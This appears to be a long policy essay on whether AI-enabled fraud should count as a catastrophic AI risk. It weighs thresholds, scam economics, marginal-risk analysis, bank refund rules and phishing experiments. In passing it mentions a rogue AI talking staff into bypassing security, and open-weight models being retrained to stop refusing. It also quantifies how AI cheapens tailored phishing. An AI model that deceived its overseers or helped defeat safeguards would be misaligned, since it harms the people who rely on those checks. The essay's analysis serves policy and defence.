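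The breadth of a threshold also affects who opposes it. SB 1047, the predecessor of California's SB 53, set its main financial threshold at $500 million. In an online forum thread, *What prevents SB 1047 from triggering on deep fake porn*, one participant asked whether fraud with cloned voices could reach that figure. Others doubted that a court would read the bill that broadly. Another commenter saw no reason to exclude such fraud, arguing that a developer whose model enabled $500 million of it should have been more careful. The first participant replied that including it would effectively outlaw open-source models for generating video and audio.

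A forum thread is weak evidence about the law, but it illustrates how quickly a dispute about catastrophe becomes one about everyday software. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, recalls in a *Scaling Laws* podcast interview that opponents of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, described a bill "way bigger and more expansive" than the real one (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025).

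The simplest answer to the alarm argument is to set a higher threshold, as the wording of Meta's scam scenario does. Supporters of exclusion can reply that nobody has a well-established test for that level. Meta has not yet specified one, and Karnofsky found few plans for evaluating non-political persuasion that were tied to a particular risk. This reply will no longer hold if someone builds a good test.

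Fraud might also deserve attention as an early sign of wider capability. A long con requires a model to plan over months, keep up a false identity and judge a stranger's mood, and a model that could deceive a victim this way might also deceive its developer's employees. Karnofsky makes a similar point about persuasion in general, which he includes partly as a "general warning sign" of other risks, such as a rogue AI talking staff into bypassing security.

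*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models how testers keep track of danger as AI improves. It concludes that they should balance tests for the most severe capabilities with tests close to what current systems can do, to limit how far their knowledge falls behind. However, the model assumes that the tests can be put in order, and it is unclear whether skill at fraud comes before skill at building weapons or has little to do with it.

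Supporters of exclusion can still watch for early signs of dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky leaves some dangerous capabilities off his list because another tripwire already serves as a proxy for them. Similarly, a developer could measure persuasion and autonomy, partly through simulated scams, without treating fraud itself as a reason to withhold a model. OpenAI's framework covers only half of this approach, since it still includes research on long-range autonomy but has dropped persuasion.

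### Phishing and credibility

Most people with an email account have received a phishing message and deleted it. If an advocate cites phishing as evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, a sceptical legislator may assume that the advocate's other examples are just as familiar and survivable.

Some writers also warn that broad definitions could make AI safety politically divisive. City Journal's *Europe Blunders on AI* (2024) criticises the EU AI Act for treating hiring software as high-risk, and warns that confusing such rules with AI safety could polarise the subject in the United States. It prefers a narrow law aimed at "truly catastrophic risks". Albergotti expects "toxic political discourse" if the people guarding against bioweapons also have to oversee the diversity of AI-generated images. A narrow definition can also win support from people who would reject a broad one. Salib (2025),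 a law professor, says he is sceptical of AI regulation in general but supports targeted rules for catastrophic risks.

These writers were mostly worried about bias and diversity, which divide American politicians far more than fraud does. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on an AI bill of rights, defended a broad definition of AI safety to Albergotti and named consumer fraud against older people among several issues with some bipartisan support. Adding fraud is therefore unlikely to make catastrophic-risk law a partisan cause, but it could make the law look trivial.

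Old warnings do get used against new ones. OpenAI's modest warning about GPT-2 in 2019 made Anthropic's much better-founded warning about Claude Mythos easier to dismiss in 2026. OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, partly because it feared that people would use it to automate spam and phishing. When Anthropic announced Mythos, Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, cited the GPT-2 episode as the start of a seven-year routine of "scare, hype, release". Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, advised discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until others could verify them. Yet Mythos had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, as Anthropic reported.

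The same episode shows that a narrow definition gives little protection against dismissal. Critics dismissed the warning even though large-scale discovery of software flaws would be on almost anyone's short list of severe AI risks.

In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) argues that the narrow approach also has a credibility problem, because a debate dominated by human extinction can persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations and make practical lawmakers suspect science fiction. Fraud would at least be familiar to lawmakers, and supporters of exclusion can still cite it as proof that criminals misuse AI, provided they call it fraud. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from AI, gave Albergotti similar advice: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes."

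### Fraud outside the top tier

Developers that leave fraud out of their catastrophic-risk frameworks still ban it in their usage policies and remove accounts they find being used for it. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it said it would handle the problem instead through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse of its products.

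Legislators can also address different AI harms separately. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. It argues that calling all of them "AI legislation" obscures the issues, and it sorts the harms into six categories so that each can be considered separately. Wiener likewise distinguishes the catastrophic risk his bills cover from discrimination, job losses and harm to mental health, all of which he regards as legitimate concerns.

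The lower tier is weaker, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that company frameworks concentrate on a subset of risks and give less emphasis to other prominent harms, such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate images. A usage policy binds customers but does not require the developer to test for fraud. OpenAI's substitutes for its persuasion category also lean towards politics and include little specific to theft. A supporter of exclusion could accept all of this and favour a consumer-protection law that requires developers to test for fraud and publish the results, as long as a bad result did not by itself stop a release.

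## The case for counting fraud as a potentially catastrophic harm

People who want large-scale fraud on the list of catastrophic risks make several different claims, often without separating them. Some argue that scam losses are already catastrophic in total. Others expect losses to jump as AI removes a limit on how many scams criminals can run. Still others think fraud could combine with disinformation and concentrated power to make institutions fail. Each claim needs different evidence, and accepting one doesn't require accepting the rest. Some also object that thresholds based on mass death unfairly ignore people AI is already hurting.

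### Adding up the losses

Scammers took about $68 billion from American adults in 2025, according to *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Ash, 2026), an article on a Gallup survey of 5,173 people. An industrial accident that cost this much would pass California's financial threshold 68 times over. On the aggregate argument, losses this large are a severe harm to society, and it matters little that they came from millions of separate thefts.

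The damage goes beyond money. Among adults who were scammed in 2025 or lived with someone who was, 21% reported severe financial hardship and 73% said the scam had hurt their mental health or wellbeing. Even when someone else in the household was the main victim, 65% said their own wellbeing had suffered. Some victims became less willing to shop online or deal with unfamiliar businesses, which also hurts honest companies. The hardship and wellbeing figures cover only that year's scams and cannot show how long the distress lasts.

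Nearly all the money lost in the survey came from a minority of the scams. Victims lost $500 or less in 56% of the scams, but the average loss was $5,578. Even if each of those smaller losses had been $500, together they would have made up only about 5% of the total. Some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars.

But this argument seems to make ordinary crime a catastrophe as well. Gallup counted all scams, including those by criminals who had never used a chatbot. A year's car thefts or burglaries also add up to a large number.

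Supporters of the aggregate argument can accept this. They can reply that ordinary fraud may be a national catastrophe that people have got used to, and that a law about AI should address the part that AI adds. A developer can do nothing about car theft, but it can make its model less useful to scammers. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on marginal risk, the losses that would not have happened without AI, so the $68 billion figure no longer settles it.

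Even if a year's losses counted together, the $1 billion threshold would cause difficulty, because AI would pass it by being responsible for only about 1.5% of the 2025 total. Smartphones and messaging apps would presumably pass it too. A legislature could set a higher threshold for annual totals, such as $20 billion in losses added by AI, which would at least distinguish a modest contribution from an enormous one. It would also have to decide whether each developer is responsible for its own model's share or all of them are responsible for the total.

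### Removing the labour limit

The staff of a scam compound can type only so many conversations at once. The step-change argument is that AI could remove this limit, and losses could then rise abruptly. This argument avoids the objection that fraud is ordinary crime, because it concerns only an increase that criminals could not achieve with their existing staff.

This is the scenario behind Meta's Cyber 3 outcome, and it involves much more than writing messages. The capabilities Meta describes include creating and running tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts while getting past verification checks. They also include moving stolen money through chains of bank accounts, payment services and cryptocurrency wallets, and adapting to anti-laundering controls. Meta expects this to let scam centres process their takings faster than "manual bottlenecks" previously allowed.

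The staffing of a real operation gives a rough idea of how much AI could increase the number of scams. In the 300-person Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues described, 87% of the staff worked on the early stages of conversation, leaving about 39 people for everything else. If a model took over all the early work and the syndicate moved the other 261 people into the remaining jobs, the same workforce could run nearly eight times as many scams.

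That figure is an upper limit for this kind of automation, and the real increase could be well below it. The syndicates reserve the final stage for their best operators and might struggle to find eight times as many. Laundering could become the new bottleneck, so it matters that Meta's scenario automates the movement of money as well as the conversations. The supply of rich, trusting people is also limited. Operators currently drop targets who seem poor, but those targets would be worth pursuing if conversation cost almost nothing. The number of victims could then grow much faster than the total stolen.

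A steady rise in reported losses would be weak evidence of a step change, because losses can also rise when more people pay online or more victims come forward. Evidence from inside the operations would be better. Automation would be the likely explanation if takings per worker rose several times over, or if compounds cut most of their staff and still stole as much as before. Another possible sign would be long scams in languages that the syndicates had never hired people to speak. A surge in victims and a fall in the average loss would also be consistent with automation, since together they would suggest that poorer targets had become worth the effort.

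The evidence so far suggests that scammers use AI heavily but that it has not caused a sharp change in fraud. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to the low cost of trafficked labour. However, a scam compound must also pay for buildings, guards and a supply of captive workers, and a gang that ran its scams with software could do without most of these. Fraud could therefore change quickly once a model could run a whole scam, even if partial automation had saved little.

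Supporters of inclusion can also object to waiting for crime figures. Rules on biological weapons apply before any attack, and Meta states that the catastrophic outcomes it defines need not reflect what its models can do now. Before losses rise, a developer could test in simulation whether a model can keep up a long deception, manage many accounts or move money past realistic checks. Such a test would show what a gang could attempt. Losses would still depend on how fast banks and platforms responded, so a high score would be a reason for concern but would not predict a jump in losses.

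This is the easiest argument for inclusion to test because it predicts specific changes in how scam operations work. If capable models become cheap and those changes never happen, the argument will look wrong.

### Fraud as one strain among many

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, distinguish adding up the harms of everyday chatbot use from asking whether those harms make one another worse. For example, a request for information can become more persuasive after trust has developed, which is also how romance-baiting scams work. They argue that vivid catastrophes draw attention away from harms that build up through repetition, which are harder to notice, attribute to AI and measure. They do not claim that all such harms are as severe as existential threats. Fraud fits their description only partly, because a theft is an identifiable event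 involving a specific sum, though the loss of trust that follows fits better.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) presents the most ambitious version of the idea. The paper defines a decisive risk as the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk leads to the same outcome through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

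Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Criminals break into household devices and steal identities on a wide scale, forged messages convincingly imitate people the recipients trust, and automation and surveillance strain the economy and politics. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe official information cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. She answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's societies are far more closely connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted the whole world.

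Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues similarly that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, that these harms will interact to do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. The paper briefly mentions phishing as something that language models can already assist and that helps attackers get into computer systems. It does not discuss consumer fraud as a harm of its own.

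Fraud could contribute to the second step he describes. He argues that some harms weaken society's general ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest and a weaker state. Constant emergencies use up money and attention, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals. Wealthy people can protect themselves from much of the damage, so they have less reason to act, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Mass fraud could plausibly add to the strain on resources by tying up police and bank staff. It could also add to the confusion, since people who have learned to distrust every call from a bank or government office may ignore a real warning.

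The cumulative argument offers mechanisms but no estimate of their strength. Bales cites historical work to support one of them, the link between inequality and instability. He says he wants only to show that the danger is plausible enough to explore, much as NASA studies ways a mission could fail without predicting that it will. He also sets aside the ways AI might help defenders. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need ways to identify critical thresholds, map the feedback loops and calculate how small risks combine.

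Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more basic criticism that Kasirzadeh's scenario and a similar one, in which humans gradually lose influence to AI, contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People in these scenarios hardly resist, although workers have often organised against disruptive technology, from the Luddites' machine-breaking to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. He thinks such conflict could itself be very disruptive, but he expects many possible paths, including reversals, rather than a steady decline.

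The criticism is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes partial recoveries, and she leaves open the question of when corrective feedback stops working. Bales, whom Jedlička does not analyse in detail, notes that a dramatic accident might encourage careful regulation. But neither shows that the corrections would be too weak, and with fraud the corrections are easy to see. The wariness that Gallup found among victims harms honest businesses, but it should also make further scams harder. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

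It is also unclear how much fraud contributes to these scenarios. In Kasirzadeh's story, the power grids would still fail without the stolen identities and forged messages. Her comparison with climate change suggests that fraud could still matter as one of many harms that add up. Removing any one greenhouse gas emission would change almost nothing, but together emissions can do irreversible damage.

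But people deal with that kind of problem by monitoring and reducing the total, and Kasirzadeh recommends something similar. She proposes that a network of bodies monitor accumulative risks in particular sectors and share their findings, and she reserves centralised control of advanced AI development for decisive risks. A government could accept her whole argument and still see no reason to require models to pass a fraud test before release.

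### Who the thresholds leave out

One argument for counting fraud is fairness, because a definition that counts only mass deaths and enormous losses may overlook harm that falls more heavily on some groups. Ash reports that 7% of American adults without a bachelor's degree were scammed in 2025, compared with 4% of graduates. The rate was 9% for Hispanic adults, 8% for Black adults and 5% for white adults. Households earning less than $80,000 suffered more hardship.

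A dollar threshold is also biased toward victims with the most to lose. A theft of $1.1 billion from one large company would pass California's financial threshold. Stealing $400 from each of two million poor households might cause far more misery, but the total of $800 million would fall short even if the law allowed the losses to be added together.

Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, made the moral point directly in a London speech during the first global AI safety summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She said AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals.

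Her question makes it hard to dismiss such harms, but it does not help much in choosing between them, because a car crash can also be existential for the person in the car. Supporters of a high threshold can say that it sets priorities for one set of safeguards and is not a judgment about whose suffering matters. A pandemic would kill poor people too, probably in greater numbers. The complaint is stronger if the other safeguards are weak, because a low-priority harm may then get no protection at all.

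Alondra Nelson told Albergotti that academic researchers and technology companies' trust-and-safety teams did the founding work on AI safety and always defined it broadly. She said the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute tried to narrow the term to technical problems with future systems, while Harris's speech confirmed that American policy included consumer fraud against older people. Nelson had already argued for a broad approach in *Science*, where *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate.

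Others give a different history. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, conclude that the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Their evidence carries some weight because it goes against their own preference, which is for the field to include all work that aims to reduce harm from AI and to judge each project on its merits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could cause human extinction, suspects a hostile motive for broadening the term. He told Albergotti that some AI bias researchers were trying to take over the vocabulary of work on preventing extinction in order to end that work.

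The history matters less than either side suggests. Catastrophic risks are only some of the risks that AI safety covers, so fraud can be an AI safety problem without being a catastrophic risk. Judging harms on their merits may still mean ranking them by severity.

Nelson's account of American policy is partly right. Harris's speech does not mention fraud, but a fact sheet issued with it, the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), promises action against criminals who use cloned voices to steal from vulnerable people, especially the elderly. (Gallup later found no difference between age groups in how often people were scammed, though older victims may still lose more.) The White House treated fraud as a matter of AI safety but looked for a remedy in the telephone network, planning a hackathon in which teams would build software to detect and block fraudulent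 calls and texts.

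## The case for governing AI-enabled fraud through banks, platforms and criminal law

A scammer with a convincing message still has to deliver it, keep the victim talking and collect the money. That takes an email service, social network or telephone company, and usually at least one bank. Supporters of the third position want to stop fraud at those points and have the police pursue the criminals. They can agree that fraud does enormous harm and still think a model developer's safety framework is a poor tool against it, because their concern is where a defence works best.

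### One email, two purposes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the argument in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay for their newsletter. In their own small tests, they had found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person. But they pointed out that a phishing email is just a regular email. It might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask her to open an attachment, and a real project manager could ask a model for the same text. The malicious part is the attachment, which the criminal never has to show to the model.

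They argue that the only way to make a model refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. With any weaker restriction, the model will refuse some honest users and still help criminals who describe the task innocently. Better safety training would not solve this, because writing a work email doesn't break the model's rules. Hoffmann, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the same problem as a trade-off between preventing misuse and preserving use.

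Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same argument to biological weapons, because most of what a would-be attacker needs to ask concerns ordinary biology. Someone who wants catastrophic-risk rules to cover pathogens but not scams therefore also needs to argue that refusals would burden legitimate users more in the case of scams. A note in the essay on sexual imagery partly supports this claim. A model cannot tell whether the person in a picture consented, but many developers accept a blanket refusal to generate nudes, whereas refusing to write any email would be hard to justify. A developer could similarly block a narrow set of virology questions without most customers noticing.

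In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They differ from O'Keefe mainly on how common the exceptions are.

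### Marginal risk, step by step

The marginal-risk framework of Kapoor and colleagues is a way to test how much a better phishing model would matter given existing defences. The co-authors include Narayanan and Alondra Nelson, who wants a broad definition of AI safety. The group wrote the framework for models with downloadable weights, but its six steps work for any model. They used it to grade seven earlier studies of misuse, including Julian Hazell's 2023 paper on spear phishing.

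| Step | What an analyst must establish | Hazell's spear-phishing paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Clear: low-skilled criminals plan the scam and leave the writing to a model |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm happens without the model | Partial: examples of successful phishing, but no wider estimate of the harm |
| 3. Existing defences | What already prevents that harm, and how well | Missing: little on how well email services and operating systems stop such messages |
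| 4. Marginal risk | How much harm the model adds, given steps 2 and 3 | Missing: no analysis of whether a model helps messages get past those defences |
| 5. New defences | How easily society could adapt to the added risk | Partial: some discussion of AI-based defences, but not of whether anyone needs them |
| 6. Assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Missing: no examination of the assumption that existing defences will fail |

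Six of the seven studies had gaps. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that a study with gaps could still be correct, but that it could not show on its own that open models had increased the risk to society.

A reader of the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil asked how its writers could find no evidence of marginal risk when Hazell had shown that models help criminals send far more spear-phishing emails. Hazell studied what a criminal could send, not how many more people would lose money. But the reader had a point, because good filters don't by themselves show that the marginal risk is low. If a filter stops 99% of messages, a criminal who sends ten times as many still gets ten times as many through, unless the extra volume makes the campaign easier to spot.

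### A baseline that moves

The idea of marginal risk has spread widely since 2024. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing each open model with existing tools and with closed models, but they report that most current evaluations still don't do this systematically.

Developers also disagree about what to compare a model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists four baselines they use: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes clauses that let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker safeguards.

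Measuring a new model's marginal risk against the AI models already available, instead of a world without modern AI, could hide a large increase in fraud. If each of ten successive models raised scam losses by 5% over the one before, every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk while losses rose by 63%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this danger.

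A fixed baseline avoids the problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates the risk in each of its scenarios if attackers made no significant use of AI, and again if all of them used it fully. One scenario covers phishing and business email compromise. The method suits fraud well because fraud losses have been measured for a long time.

One of the framework's early results shows how quickly an assessment can go out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. They assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and said the risk would change as models improved. Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, concluded in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that AI currently favours attackers in this field and may do so for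 some time. A finding that AI adds little to phishing would also need regular review.

### Matching the defence to the harm

Hoffmann sorts AI incidents by six ways the harm can come about. Three are intentional: people design a system to do harm, misuse an ordinary one, or attack someone else's. The other three are unintentional: the AI makes an error, its human supervisors fail to catch a problem, or a working system does damage because someone put it in the wrong setting. She argues that no single approach can prevent all six.

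AI-enabled fraud can involve several of these mechanisms. A scammer who uses an ordinary chatbot is misusing it, while a programmer who builds a chatbot for scammers has designed it for harm. Legislators can ban chatbots built for scammers, but they can hardly ban every chatbot a scammer might find useful. It is also an AI error if a bank's fraud-detection software freezes an honest customer's account. Hoffmann's remedy for such errors is a complaints procedure with human review. Stronger checks at banks will probably stop more legitimate payments, so a policy that relies on banks needs this remedy too.

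For phishing emails, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses, both of which have improved over about two decades. These tools can check the link or attachment, which was never part of the AI model's input.

Cloned voices are harder to deal with because people recognise each other by face and voice, and the internet has no widely accepted, secure substitute. Rescorla mentions a mother who paid $15,000 after hearing a fake of her daughter claiming to be in legal trouble, and a Swiss businessman who sent several million francs to someone imitating his business partner. He suggests wider use of STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards that lets telephone networks check that a call comes from the number it displays. He also suggests ways to verify callers by name, and clearer warnings about unverified calls.

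He doesn't expect a complete solution. A scammer posing as someone's daughter can explain an unfamiliar number by saying she has lost her phone. Criminals also deceived people by telephone before they could clone voices.

Criminal law covers all these schemes, since fraud is a crime whether or not the criminal used AI. But the people responsible are hard to catch. Most victims' police cannot reach the romance-baiting compounds of Southeast Asia, for example. This is one reason to put duties on banks and platforms, which a government can reach.

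### Who pays when a scam succeeds

A bank has a stronger reason to stop scams if it must refund the victims. Since 7 October 2024 the United Kingdom has required refunds for many cases of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal persuades someone to send money from their own account. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* explains the terms. The firms that sent and received the money split the cost, up to £85,000 per claim. They may charge the victim £50 or £100, unless the victim is vulnerable. They can refuse a customer who was complicit in the fraud or particularly careless. The regulator had planned a maximum of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns.

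The rule does not cover card payments, international transfers or cryptocurrency transactions. These are large gaps for romance-baiting scams, which often involve cryptocurrency.

Within its limits, the rule seems to work. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's payments regulator, the PSR, estimated that the policy had cut APP losses by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. Firms now refund 97% of claims within the rule, and the rate across all APP claims has risen from 54% to 65%. The firms with the most fraud beforehand improved the most, as one would expect if the cost of refunds had changed their behaviour. The review found that the refund rule was a significant reason for firms' action against fraud, but not the only one.

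Some people worried that customers would take less care if they expected a refund. The regulator's data for the first 18 months (PSR, 2026) gave no indication that customers had become significantly less cautious.

Yet total losses from APP fraud are rising again, reaching £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). This does not contradict the review, which compared losses with an estimate of what they would have been without the rule. Refunds have not been enough to bring total losses down, but the totals alone cannot show whether criminals have moved to payments that the rule leaves out or whether scams of every kind have grown.

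The British rule also puts the whole cost of refunds on payment firms, so a social network that carries a scammer's advertisement currently pays none of it. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, says that two-thirds of APP scams begin on technology platforms, as Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026) reports. The association wants stronger obligations on technology and telephone companies, though banks have an obvious interest in sharing the cost.

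Australia spreads the responsibility more widely. Its Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, provides for duties on banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams. The maximum penalties exceed A$50 million. The framework does not guarantee refunds, so a victim who wants compensation generally has to show that a company failed in its duties.

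Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers certain phishing scams. The bank bears the loss if it neglected its duties. If the bank complied but the telephone company did not, the telephone company pays. If both complied, the victim bears the loss. The scheme excludes payments that the victim authorised, the kind the British rule covers.

None of these schemes makes AI developers pay. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is unfair. They write that downstream defences impose "a great cost on the rest of society" and that developers, who profit from good uses of AI, should morally bear some of the cost of harmful ones. They know of no legal tool that would make them do so.

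### What a developer can see

Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example concerns a model that drafts a single message. If an AI agent ran a whole romance-baiting scam, its context would include every step of the deception, from the false identity to the invented fees. Because no honest business needs that sequence, a model could reasonably refuse to continue, and its developer could test whether it did.

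This objection is strong against full automation, but weak when human workers run part of the operation. Syndicates already pass victims from one worker to another, and if a model handled only the early stages, its part of the conversation might look like little more than a friendly chat. But a gang that divides the work to hide its purpose needs people to coordinate the parts, so it saves less by automating.

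Developers of hosted models can also look for patterns across many conversations, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider far easier than building safety into the model. An investigator can examine hundreds of requests from one account and may be able to link them to a past attack. The risk of suspension or prosecution might deter some criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

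Under their position, the developer would still have a duty to monitor how customers use the model. The case for inclusion differs mainly in timing, because a catastrophic-risk law would also require the developer to assess the danger before release.

Another objection is that banks and platforms may adapt too slowly. In Ireland, more than 10% of people reported being a victim of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2019, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026). AI may not have caused the increase, but existing defences did not prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence that most measures to make society more resilient work against AI-related harms. Britain's refund rule is unusual in having measured results, but they concern fraud in general rather than AI-enabled fraud specifically.

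Narayanan and Kapoor want to give defenders earlier warning. They propose that testers find out what criminals could do with the latest models, for example by trying to automate an attack from the first search of a victim's social media to the theft of data. Banks and platforms could then prepare. Developers have little incentive to do this testing well, because they might discover a danger they cannot fix and then have to admit that they released the model anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend that independent groups lead the work.

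### Models that anyone can download

A developer can monitor only the models it hosts. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where its developer cannot see the conversations or close an account. The developer also cannot recall the model after releasing it. Rescorla notes that users can leave out the developer's filters and retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and that uncensored versions of popular models are widely available. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, which is close enough for writing most scam messages.

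Rescorla concludes that nobody can realistically keep well-funded attackers from using AI, so policy has to deal with the consequences of misuse. For fraud, this is probably the strongest argument for relying on banks and telephone networks, which can block a payment or a call no matter which model the criminal used.

Controls on hosted models still have some use. The scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied relied on ChatGPT, a hosted service, so stricter monitoring would at least have inconvenienced them. They might then have switched to an open model, but Tse and colleagues point out that running the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which could slow down smaller gangs. Even a few months' delay would give banks some time to adapt.

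Open weights can also support the case for testing before release, because the developer cannot withhold the model afterwards. Tse and colleagues suggest that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They also treat society's defences as part of the threshold, so the same model might be too dangerous only in countries that cannot absorb the added risk. On that view, a developer deciding whether to release an open model that is good at fraud would need to know how well banks and telephone companies can stop scams.

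## How much AI helps a fraudster: evidence from experiments

A developer has to know how much a new model helps scammers before it can judge whether banks and telephone companies could cope with it. Researchers have tested this on people and in simulations. They agree that AI makes tailored messages very cheap to produce, but their results differ on whether those messages are as convincing as a skilled person's. None of their experiments followed a scam as far as the theft of real money.

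### Persuasion, cost and scale

A model can make each message more persuasive, so that more readers fall for the scam. It can also reduce what the scammer spends to gain each victim, or let a gang run more scams at once without hiring anyone. A model may help in only some of these ways. Even if it writes no better than the scammer does, it can make him much richer by reducing his spending or letting him run more scams.

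Suppose a scammer sends 1,000 tailored emails. One recipient in ten clicks the link, one in fifty of those who click loses money, and the average loss is $1,250. These figures are the same whether a person or a model writes the emails, but each email costs $2 in labor if a person writes it and 20 cents if a model does.

| | By hand | With AI | With AI, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
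| Cost of the emails | $2,000 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Victims | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Takings | $2,500 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Cost per victim | $1,000 | $100 | $100 |
| Profit | $500 | $2,300 | $23,000 |

Switching to AI makes the scammer's profit 4.6 times as high, even though no more people fall for the scam. If he spends the savings on more emails, he makes 46 times his original profit. He could easily make less than that, because the 46-fold figure assumes that the extra 9,000 people are as easy to fool as the first 1,000 and that filters and banks stop no larger a share of the bigger campaign.

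Lower costs also make it profitable to target victims who would lose less. If the average loss were only $500, the first 1,000 emails would bring in $1,000. The scammer would lose $1,000 if he wrote them himself but make $800 if he used a model.

Emails are only part of the cost, though. If a fake website and money laundering cost a further $500 per victim, AI cuts the total cost for the first 1,000 emails from $3,000 to $1,200, a saving of 60%, compared with 90% on the emails alone.

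### Tailored phishing emails

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing emails, and split them at random into four groups of about 25. One group got an ordinary scam email and another got an email written by human experts. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile and composed a tailored email. In one of those groups, a person checked the tool's work before the emails went out.

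In the control group, 12% of people clicked a link, compared with 54% of those targeted by human experts, 54% of those targeted by the AI tool and 56% of those targeted by the tool with a human checker.

The trial was too small to establish that AI equals human experts at phishing, though many people have taken it to show this. With about 25 people in a group, a measured rate of 54% could be roughly 20 percentage points too high or too low. The gap between the tailored emails and the ordinary scam is much too large to be explained by the small sample. The trial also did not compare the tool with an expert who had studied each target, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research, while the tool wrote a different email for each person.

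To compare costs, the researchers did the tool's job by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes per target. At the hourly wages used elsewhere in the paper, that labor costs about $19 in the United States or $3 in Russia. The tool did the same work for about four cents.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but this figure is much less reliable. It depends on how many of the people who click then lose money. They found no credible estimate of this, so they used rates from marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. Once they included the cost of developing the tool, a scammer had to target about 2,900 people to break even at the highest rate and about 54,000 at the lowest.

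Their profit model also assumes that human experts spend 30 minutes on every recipient. In the trial, experts wrote one email for about 25 people, which works out to little more than a minute per person, or about 11 cents at the Russian wage. The researchers reply that such an email would work less well on a larger and more varied group. That is probably right, but it means AI saves least when the targets have a lot in common.

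*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, reported the same click rates in a journal in June 2026. Despite the later date, these rates do not measure newer models.

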